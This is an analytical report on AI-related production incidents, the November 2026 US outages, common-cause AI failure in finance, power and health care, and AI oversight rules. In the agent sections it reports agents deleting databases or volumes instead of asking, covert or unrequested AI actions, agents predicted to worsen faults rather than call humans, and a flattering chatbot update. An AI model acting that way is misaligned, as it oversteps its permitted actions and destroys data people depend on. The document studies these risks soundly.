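Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports on a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging software. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. Of those leaders, 81% reported at least one "production incident or service outage" in the previous six months that was "linked to" AI coding tools.

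With 300 respondents, chance alone would move that figure by only about four percentage points either way. The wording is a much bigger problem. A "production incident" can be a nationwide outage or a broken button, and "linked to" doesn't mean "caused by". Large companies also have many incidents with or without AI. If a typical respondent's company had 20 incidents in six months, and each had an 8% chance of involving AI-written code, about 81% of companies would have at least one such incident. The headline figure could therefore be accurate even if AI-written code played a part in only about 8% of incidents.

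Perhaps more worryingly, the leaders also told Undo that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. This is only an estimate from managers, and Undo benefits if companies worry about bugs, but engineers will struggle to repair code they don't fully understand.

*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) makes an even stronger claim. The survey apparently comes from Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses. "Gone rogue" could mean deleting a database or offering a customer an unauthorised discount. The figure is also unlikely to describe UK firms in general. In the four-country survey of executives, 69% of firms used AI of any kind. If the UK is typical, more than seven in ten UK firms using AI would need to have had a rogue agent for the figure to hold.

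The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, instead counted individual cases in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, and found 698 between October 2025 and March 2026 (Chandler, in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). About four cases a day is tiny compared with the use of AI worldwide, but companies have little reason to publicise their own. Neither the surveys nor this count can show how often agents do expensive damage. A better survey would record how long the worst incident lasted, what it cost and whether the company recovered its data.

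### Should agents be on call?

Software companies keep engineers on call day and night to repair services that break. Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first instead, and he has founded a company based on that idea. An agent would investigate each alarm, fix what it could and wake a human only for a truly new problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane thinks agents can already do most of this work, but that most teams won't let them.

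Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will fix many problems but predicts a new kind of outage, in which agents meet a fault that is too difficult for them and, instead of calling a human, keep trying to fix it and make it worse. Agents have to be complex to handle many different faults, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. The engineers who step in will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

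The disagreement is mainly about whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. The evidence so far favours Hochstein. PocketOS's agent met an unexpected problem and deleted a volume instead of asking. In an unverified forum post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking an agent to analyse a connection error and finding that it had deleted the database and set up an empty one. This closely resembles the failure Hochstein fears. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause.

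Tane could still be right about the average. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults a year and human engineers take an hour to fix each one, for a total of 1,000 hours of disruption. Agents fix 950 of them in five minutes each. In 49 cases they give up after five minutes and call a human, who takes an hour. In the last case they make the fault so much worse that the repair takes three days. Total disruption falls to about 204 hours, but the longest outage grows from one hour to 72. An online shop might accept that trade, but a hospital probably shouldn't. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good data on how often agents make an outage worse.

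A sensible compromise would be to let agents investigate freely, limit them to changes that a person can undo, and stop them after one failed repair. This would be slower than Tane wants, but engineers would have much less to sort out.

### From lost data to serious harm

In the company failures so far, firms have mostly lost data, money and time. None of the accounts of PocketOS, Meta's forum agent or the Swedish series mentions a death or injury. PocketOS probably came closest to serious harm, because several small rental firms depended on its database and some might have gone out of business if Railway hadn't recovered it. The agents' behaviour in Anthropic's incidents was more alarming, but the company's assessment doesn't report lasting damage on that scale either.

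Luck and the choice of system partly explain why these incidents did not do more harm. PocketOS's customers could spend a weekend rebuilding bookings from old emails, but a hospital that lost its medication records for 30 hours would have to keep treating patients without them. The same agent could cause that without any new abilities if it had an access token for the hospital's system. At Meta, the mistake gave employees access to private data. If a similar mistake showed the public where someone was hiding from a violent partner, cutting off access two hours later might be too late.

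An agent authorized to make payments could also lose money as fast as Knight Capital's software did, unless something outside its control capped the total it could spend. When an agent controls physical equipment, its actions are hard to undo. A company can keep a deleted database recoverable for 48 hours in case somebody objects, but it can't take back a drug dose or a release of toxic gas, so the check has to come before the agent acts.

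## Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures disrupted six large American organisations, including the agency that controls the country's air traffic. AI probably contributed to at least one of these outages by finding security flaws faster than engineers could safely fix them, but nobody has reported an AI system taking down any of the six organisations. Many people suspected that AI played a larger role. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", using the Trump administration's name for AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*).

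### Six failures in six days

The next table gives each organisation's own explanation. Most come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services, for almost a day | A hidden defect from a July update |
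| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic radio and radar | A badly installed router and a flawed fibre line |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers, which ran late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | Pilots' apps, for 30 minutes | An internal system outage, with no further detail |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Trouble during "scheduled routine maintenance" |
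| 17 Nov | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |

These failures differed widely in size. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that United's outage affected fewer than 150 flights, while the FAA's led to more than 12,000 cancellations. The NSA said its most important systems kept working throughout.

Microsoft has published the most technical detail. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The July update that introduced the defect had passed its load tests, but those tests focused on weaker machines, where the problem was milder (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). On 12 November, maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from Teams had moved onto the email servers,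 and North American use was at its daily peak. When one server froze, its traffic moved to the next, which then froze too, the same kind of tight coupling that ruined Knight Capital. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Microsoft said that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents". It sells AI agents, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but its account describes a familiar kind of software failure that can be explained without an agent. The account leaves open whether an AI tool helped write the July update. Microsoft also has not explained what the update was for, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a security fix.

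### The router in El Dorado

The FAA's failure did the most damage. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to a House committee on 1 December, in testimony covered by MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026):

1. On 21 October, technicians tried to install a new router, a device that directs data across a network, at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. They failed.
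2. They came back on 13 November. The router still had trouble joining the network because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line, but a technician "forced it through".
3. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.
4. The flood spread across the FAA's network and overwhelmed it.
5. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, at times on both the main and backup lines.

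The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since 11 September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). The network recovered after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where another new router had also malfunctioned.

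The FAA estimated the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, which suggests the older equipment had very little spare capacity.

L3Harris and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that nobody had monitored the network adequately. Duffy also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including whether it misrepresented its testing. L3Harris says it will cooperate.

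AI does not appear in any of these accounts. A sudden rush to fix flaws found by AI doesn't explain the failure either, because the router was part of an overhaul of old equipment that began in 2025. The technicians also had more than three weeks between the failed installation and the second attempt, which should have been enough time to find a bad line.

### Patches for flaws that AI had found

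The main evidence against AI comes from a Washington Sun report. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises it. According to the report, Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that hurried security patches had overwhelmed their systems. Banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own software for flaws, and they feel pressure to fix them quickly because attackers have similar models.

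The report rests on three unnamed people who knew about private conversations. Even if these people described the conversations accurately, the executives may have preferred this explanation because a bank sounds less careless if it says AI has forced it to make many urgent repairs than if it says it botched an update. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats the claim with much more certainty than this evidence supports.

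For the NSA, though, a named official has also given an explanation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after an October alert about PHP, a programming language, had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he should know. The NSA's own statement mentions only maintenance, but that is compatible with his account because installing patches is a normal part of maintenance.

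The evidence about the banks is weaker. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI was finding flaws "at unprecedented speed" and that organisations were under pressure to patch them all at once, but he added that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). His spokesperson went further and linked botched patches to both the NSA and the bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). But Warner's office may have heard this from the same banks, so it may not be an independent source. Warner also wants a law that would make companies disclose AI vulnerabilities, and the outages help his case (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*).

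Administration officials described the outages as unconnected. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that they had different causes and that there was "zero evidence" of hackers or a hostile state. This doesn't contradict Warner, because several organisations rushing for the same reason can make different mistakes.

Companies are almost certainly hurrying to patch security flaws. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

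More patches mean more chances to break something, even if engineers test each one as carefully as before. Suppose, hypothetically, that each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage at a large bank. With 170 fixes a month, the bank has about a 1.7% chance of at least one such outage that month, and with 1,400 it has about a 13% chance. If rushed testing doubles the risk of each fix, the 13% rises to about 24%. The true increase may be smaller, because many of Microsoft's fixes are for products that a given bank doesn't use.

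### Why not wait?

Slowing down to test every patch can be dangerous, as the PHP flaws show. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their own sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), accepting a small disruption to avoid a worse one.

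By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). People may have overestimated the danger. Alternatively, enough of them may have patched in time, which would mean the rush to patch prevented harm that no database will record.

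Publishing a fix also makes waiting to install it riskier, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. An organisation that tests a patch for a week before installing it is therefore exposed during that week to a flaw that attackers can now find more easily.

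A sensible organisation could rush out a patch knowing that it might cause an outage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a week of testing lowers the chance of the patch causing an outage from 2% to 0.2%, and that a break-in would do 20 times as much damage as an outage. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, compares rushing out a patch to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which annoys drivers but is better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

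### Three tests for each outage

Saying that AI caused an outage can mean that an AI system took the action that broke something, or that AI put people under pressure to act. In either case, AI made a difference only if the outage would not have happened anyway.

| Outage | Did AI act? | Did AI create the pressure to act? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No, according to Microsoft | No evidence | Probably |
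| FAA | None reported | No | Almost certainly |
| JPMorgan Chase | None reported | Possibly | Unclear |
| United Airlines | None reported | No evidence | Probably |
| NSA | None reported | Yes, according to Clayton | Probably not that day |
| Apple | None reported | No evidence | Probably |

The lack of reports that AI caused any of the outages doesn't prove that it caused none. JPMorgan's bug or Apple's update could have involved AI-written code, and neither company has said whether it did. That would be unsurprising, because companies now use AI for so much of their programming, but it would be a poor reason to blame AI unless the AI-written code was the part that failed.

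The NSA outage is the hardest to judge on the last test. A network that fails to restart after a patch has a weakness that AI didn't create. A later update might have exposed it anyway, so AI may have changed only the date of the failure. Across many organisations, though, more urgent patches should cause more outages in total. If patch-related outages rose in line with Microsoft's count, and AI explained the whole increase, about seven in eight of them would be extra, but nobody could tell which ones.

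The cluster is weak evidence of a common cause. Suppose 1,000 large organisations each have an outage big enough for national news once every four years. An average six-day period would then have about four such outages, and nearly a quarter of six-day periods would have six or more by chance alone. Journalists also look harder for outages after a big one, and United's 30 minutes of trouble might have received little coverage in a quieter week. A nationwide ground stop is much rarer, with only three in the past 25 years, but of the outages in this cluster, the ground stop has the clearest explanation that doesn't involve AI.

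On present evidence, the NSA outage is a probable case of indirect harm from AI, JPMorgan's is a possible one, and the other four should not count. The NSA case would still fail Georgetown's direct-link test for AI incidents, because the AI tools found real flaws and the damage came from how people responded. It is also doubtful whether the NSA outage was serious harm, since the agency reported no loss of essential functions. The FAA outage was clearly serious, because it disrupted an essential service across a country, but a person forcing a router onto a bad line was enough to cause it without AI.

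JPMorgan could settle whether AI caused its outage by publishing what it changed before the bug appeared, whether a flaw found by AI prompted the change, and whether staff cut short the usual tests. Regulators could ask every bank for the same facts after an outage. Those facts would be far better evidence than an account of a private briefing.

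## How could one AI failure spread through finance, power or health care?

The main argument for fearing enterprise AI more than consumer AI is that many organisations could suffer the same failure at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, such as an AI model, a data feed or a cloud service. The arithmetic behind this worry is sound, but it is less clear how much banks, power companies and hospitals share, and whether a person or an automatic safeguard would stop the fault in time.

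### One failure a day, or a hundred at once

Suppose 100 firms each use AI for one important decision a day, and each decision has a 1% chance of being bad.

| | 100 independent systems | One shared model that fails everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
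| Chance that all 100 fail in a day | Effectively zero | 1 in 100 |

If the 100 firms used independent systems, ten or more systems would fail on the same day about once every 36,000 years. With the shared model, all 100 firms would fail together three or four times a year.

The average number of failures is the same in both columns, so sharing a model matters only if simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones, as they often do. If one bank's payments stop, its customers can use another bank's card, but they can't if every bank's payments stop. If damage grew with the square of the number of failures, the shared model would do about 50 times as much damage on average as separate models.

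Most real systems fall between the two columns. If only a tenth of each firm's failures came from a shared component, all 100 firms would still fail together about once every three years.

Engineers also get less warning from a shared model. In a 30-day trial, 100 independent systems would produce about 30 failures to study, while the shared model would have a 74% chance of producing none. The shared model's main advantage is that one repair fixes every copy.

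### Different models, similar mistakes

Firms that buy AI models from different suppliers may still be exposed to similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Firms' errors could therefore become more alike as they switch to better models.

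Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who have never met would make many of the same mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher treats as independent, and on which models and questions they include.

Copies of the same model are much more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers had ten copies of a model bet on the answers to 50 questions. In separate runs across four families of models, the correlation between the errors of two copies was about 0.68. The number of truly independent forecasters that a group is worth is roughly:

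group size ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

This gives about 1.4 for ten copies and only 1.5 for 100. A company that asks several copies of one model to check each other's work therefore gets little more than one opinion.

Firms can also adapt a shared model in different ways. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports tests in which sharing training data reliably made the same people lose out across several systems. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended on how each user adapted it. The right-hand column of the table is therefore a worst case.

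Much of the research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, concerns hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do damage even if no system fails. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool of candidates, and a shared algorithm ranks the candidates more accurately than either firm's staff would. Each firm gains by using it. But when both do, the second firm hires the next name on the same flawed list instead of assessing the candidates afresh, and the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on their staff.

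Raghavan has since argued that other objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however many algorithms employers use. They accept that using several algorithms brings in more information, but think that one algorithm built from many could do at least as well, if firms could build it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) modelled the hiring market and also found no grave risk to overall welfare.

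These replies are much less reassuring about power grids and hospitals. When a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects an applicant, someone else gets the job. When a diagnostic algorithm misses a tumour, no other patient benefits, and a second hospital with the same software would probably miss it too. Lending is in between, because a bank can lend to everyone who scores above its threshold, so a fault that lowers scores can reduce the total number of loans.

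### Finance: the flash crash and after

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest point. A joint inquiry by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, traced the fall partly to a mutual fund company's automated sale of $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. The company's program set its pace of selling by the amount of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price.

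High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other firms' systems paused automatically because prices were moving so strangely, which left few buyers, and some shares sold for a penny.

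An automatic brake on the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to the crash, so the large sale may not be the whole explanation.

The programs in the flash crash acted alike because they were all reacting to the same prices. They did not share a model, and most were simple by today's standards. A rule requiring banks to use different AI models would not have stopped them from acting alike, although it could reduce the number of firms making the same mistake about what a share is worth.

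Financial authorities worry that better AI could make such episodes more likely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 warns that trading systems could build up similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also describes a slower danger, in which a weakness shared by many lenders' models leads the lenders to misprice credit. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) similarly said that AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile in a crisis. It noted that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds took more than a year. The AI-run funds could all sell at once if their models respond to the same news in the same way, though fast turnover doesn't prove that they will.

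Reliance on a few suppliers is a separate problem. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the global financial system, identified banks' dependence on a few hard-to-replace AI suppliers as a weakness. According to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*, three cloud companies provide 73% of the AI infrastructure that UK financial firms use. Banks notice a cloud outage at once, but a shared model that misjudges risk can keep running normally for years.

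AI still rarely makes financial decisions entirely on its own. When the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024, only 2% of the AI uses that firms reported did so. In April 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that threatened the whole system. The Bank is now testing whether AI agents would "herd", or all trade in the same direction, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

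The authorities' more recent warnings are mostly about attackers. In July 2026 the committee said that advances in AI had significantly increased the risks from cyberattacks and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, similarly warned finance ministers in August (Financial Stability Board (2026)). A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in software that hundreds of banks run could make many of them fail at once, even if none of them uses AI.

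Finance has strong safeguards against sudden falls in share prices. After 2010, US regulators added limits on how far a single share can move before trading pauses, and they tightened the thresholds for halting the whole market. Market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the exchanges kept functioning. A firm can also fail without causing the wider market to fail, as Knight Capital did.

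But pausing trading in one market can disrupt another. In October 2016 the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading. Central banks later listed a pause in futures trading among the likely causes, because many traders used futures prices to set their own and withdrew when those prices were unavailable. Credit also has no equivalent of a trading pause. If many lenders used models that underestimated the same risk, the market would look calm until borrowers stopped paying.

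### Power and industry: what AI may control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The advice describes how companies use or could use AI at different levels of control in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

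| Level | Example of the equipment | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | A device that keeps one process steady | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| Supervision of one process | A control-room screen | Early warning of a fault |
| Supervision of a whole site | Records from many machines | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
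| Business networks | Office computers | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows |

The guidance permits many uses of AI but treats language models differently from smaller predictive models. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. Companies should preferably send data out to the AI rather than give it a permanent connection into the control network, so that the equipment would be protected even if an attacker took over the model.

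This advice is sensible but voluntary, and companies may not always know when it applies. Some suppliers now build AI into control equipment, and some of those devices need an internet connection. CISA and its partners tell operators to ask suppliers for details and for the ability to switch off AI features.

Power companies appear to use AI mostly for prediction. In a survey reported in L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities used it to forecast demand and 53% to monitor equipment or predict maintenance needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give human operators recommendations in real time. Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations* reports that autonomous real-time control remains limited because of security, regulatory and reliability concerns.

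That could change. A 2026 S&P Global survey found that energy companies had invested faster than other industries in AI that acts autonomously, although the money could go to agents that process invoices rather than ones that open valves. Record-keeping hasn't kept up. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

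Software that only informs people can still contribute to a disaster. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working shortly after 2 p.m., and the operators didn't realise. Over the next two hours, several power lines failed after touching trees, while the operators thought the grid was healthy. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Anderson and Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. FirstEnergy's software was not AI, but an AI tool that summarises alarms could leave operators just as unaware.

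A shared forecast could also lead many companies to make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten neighbouring power companies each expect to supply 10,000 megawatts, with a typical error of 300 megawatts, and together hold 2,500 megawatts in reserve. If their errors are independent, many cancel out, and demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve on about one day in 240. If all ten buy the same forecast and make the same error, this happens on about one day in five. These numbers are invented, and real companies already share some errors because they rely on similar weather forecasts. A grid operator that knew about the shared forecast would hold more in reserve, so the danger is greatest when nobody has noticed that the companies use the same supplier.

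Power grids have better physical safeguards than most computer systems. Protective devices disconnect a line before it melts, spare plants can start up, and as a last resort operators can cut power to some districts to save the rest. But these safeguards can also spread a fault. In 2003, protective devices disconnected overloaded lines, as designed, and the power shifted to other lines, which then overloaded. Similarly, in the FAA's November 2026 failure, a backup line carried the flood of messages.

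Manual control also depends on people who can still do the job. CISA and its partners share Bainbridge's concern that staff who rely on automation get out of practice. Regular drills without the AI would help staff keep their skills and show whether the fallback works.

### Health care: one patient at a time

The best-known surgical case involves the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. In the roughly three years before, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025, the FDA had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people had been injured, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*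 (2026).

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in Texas, in 2022 and 2023, are suing. Both allege that TruDi misled the surgeon and that a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, was damaged. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent accepted an accuracy target of only 80% for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

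The rise in reports from fewer than three a year to about 25 doesn't establish that the AI was at fault. Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often after 2021, and the most useful missing figure is the number of operations in each period. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so the two cases are less independent than reports from unconnected hospitals would be. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that began in September 2023 and was in the middle of the agency's three classes of seriousness.

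Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, made between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and even those don't show that AI was to blame. Medtronic, for example, reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. It concluded that the device had missed only one and that no patient had been harmed. The recall data are more worrying. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for comparable devices. Most AI devices can reach the US market without tests on patients, which may help explain why problems appear so soon.

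Tools that decide which patients need attention first come closer to a common-cause failure, because many hospitals buy the same one. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors recognised many of the missed cases themselves, so the harm was probably much smaller than one might expect from these figures. Epic later revised the model.

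Tools from different companies can also share an error if they all predict the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underrated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from about 18% to 47%. By industry estimates, similar tools covered some 200 million Americans a year. Switching suppliers would not have helped a hospital if the new supplier's tool also predicted costs.

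In health care, clinicians are the main check on AI errors, but they catch them inconsistently. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to assess, along with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. Even the most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Doctors may also lose skills that they stop practising. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors' detection rate fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

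Switching such tools off would also mean losing their benefits. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 20% more cancers than standard screening and cut the work of reading scans by 44% (Lång and colleagues, 2023).

Health care also has looser links than finance or power. A missed tumour in one hospital doesn't cause another hospital to miss one, so even a fault in shared software harms patients one at a time. This limits the damage in any one day but makes the fault hard to see. Suppose 500 hospitals that together see 100 urgent cases a day share a tool that sorts scans, and an update raises the tool's miss rate for urgent cases from 5% to 10%. Each hospital would miss only one extra case every 100 days, which no doctor would notice, but 500 patients would be affected in that time. Someone would have to combine the hospitals' records to find the problem.

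### Chatbots share a model too

Consumer AI is at least as concentrated as enterprise AI. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, far more than depend on any one bank or hospital, and OpenAI can quickly change the model for all of them. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. If a bad update gravely harmed one in a million weekly users, there would be about 1,200 victims, enough for a mass event.

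The reply is correct about shared faults, but most consumer harm doesn't build on itself. One person who follows bad medical advice doesn't make the next person more likely to follow it, whereas a failed power line puts more load on neighbouring lines. The number of people harmed by a bad chatbot update is therefore roughly proportional to the number of users. A company can also withdraw a bad update quickly once it notices the problem, though noticing is the hard part, as it is for the 500 hospitals.

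A failure in a consumer AI product can spread more widely when its users act through a system they share, such as a bank. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day as warnings spread online and among investors. If worried depositors moved their money on wrong advice from a popular chatbot, they could start a similar run, even if the bank used no AI. Agents that can move money for users would make the run faster, because fewer people would stop to think or stand in a queue.

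Many companies build their systems on the same models as consumer chatbots. A fault in one of those models could affect a bank's customer service, its software engineers and its customers' own chatbots on the same day. People who would normally catch the bank's mistake might miss it if they used the same model to check.

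## Who oversees each side, and where are the gaps?

Different authorities oversee enterprise and consumer AI under different laws. If a bank and its customers use the same AI model, for example, the bank's regulator can ask how the bank uses it but has little say over the customers' chatbots. Consumer rules mostly cover what a company may offer its users and what it must tell them, while enterprise rules mostly cover how an organisation tests a system and responds when it fails. The next table summarises oversight of both as of early December 2026.

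| Rule | Side | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion-chatbot law | Consumer | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU duty to tell people they are talking to a machine | Both | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | Mostly consumer | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Enterprise | Start on 2 December 2027 |
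| EU duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mostly enterprise | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| US security guidance for AI in critical infrastructure | Enterprise | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Model makers | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

### Laws on chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, so it probably applies to ChatGPT as well as to apps like Character.AI. The company must have a procedure to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. If it knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least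 $1,000 per violation. A New York law in force since November 2025 has similar requirements but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

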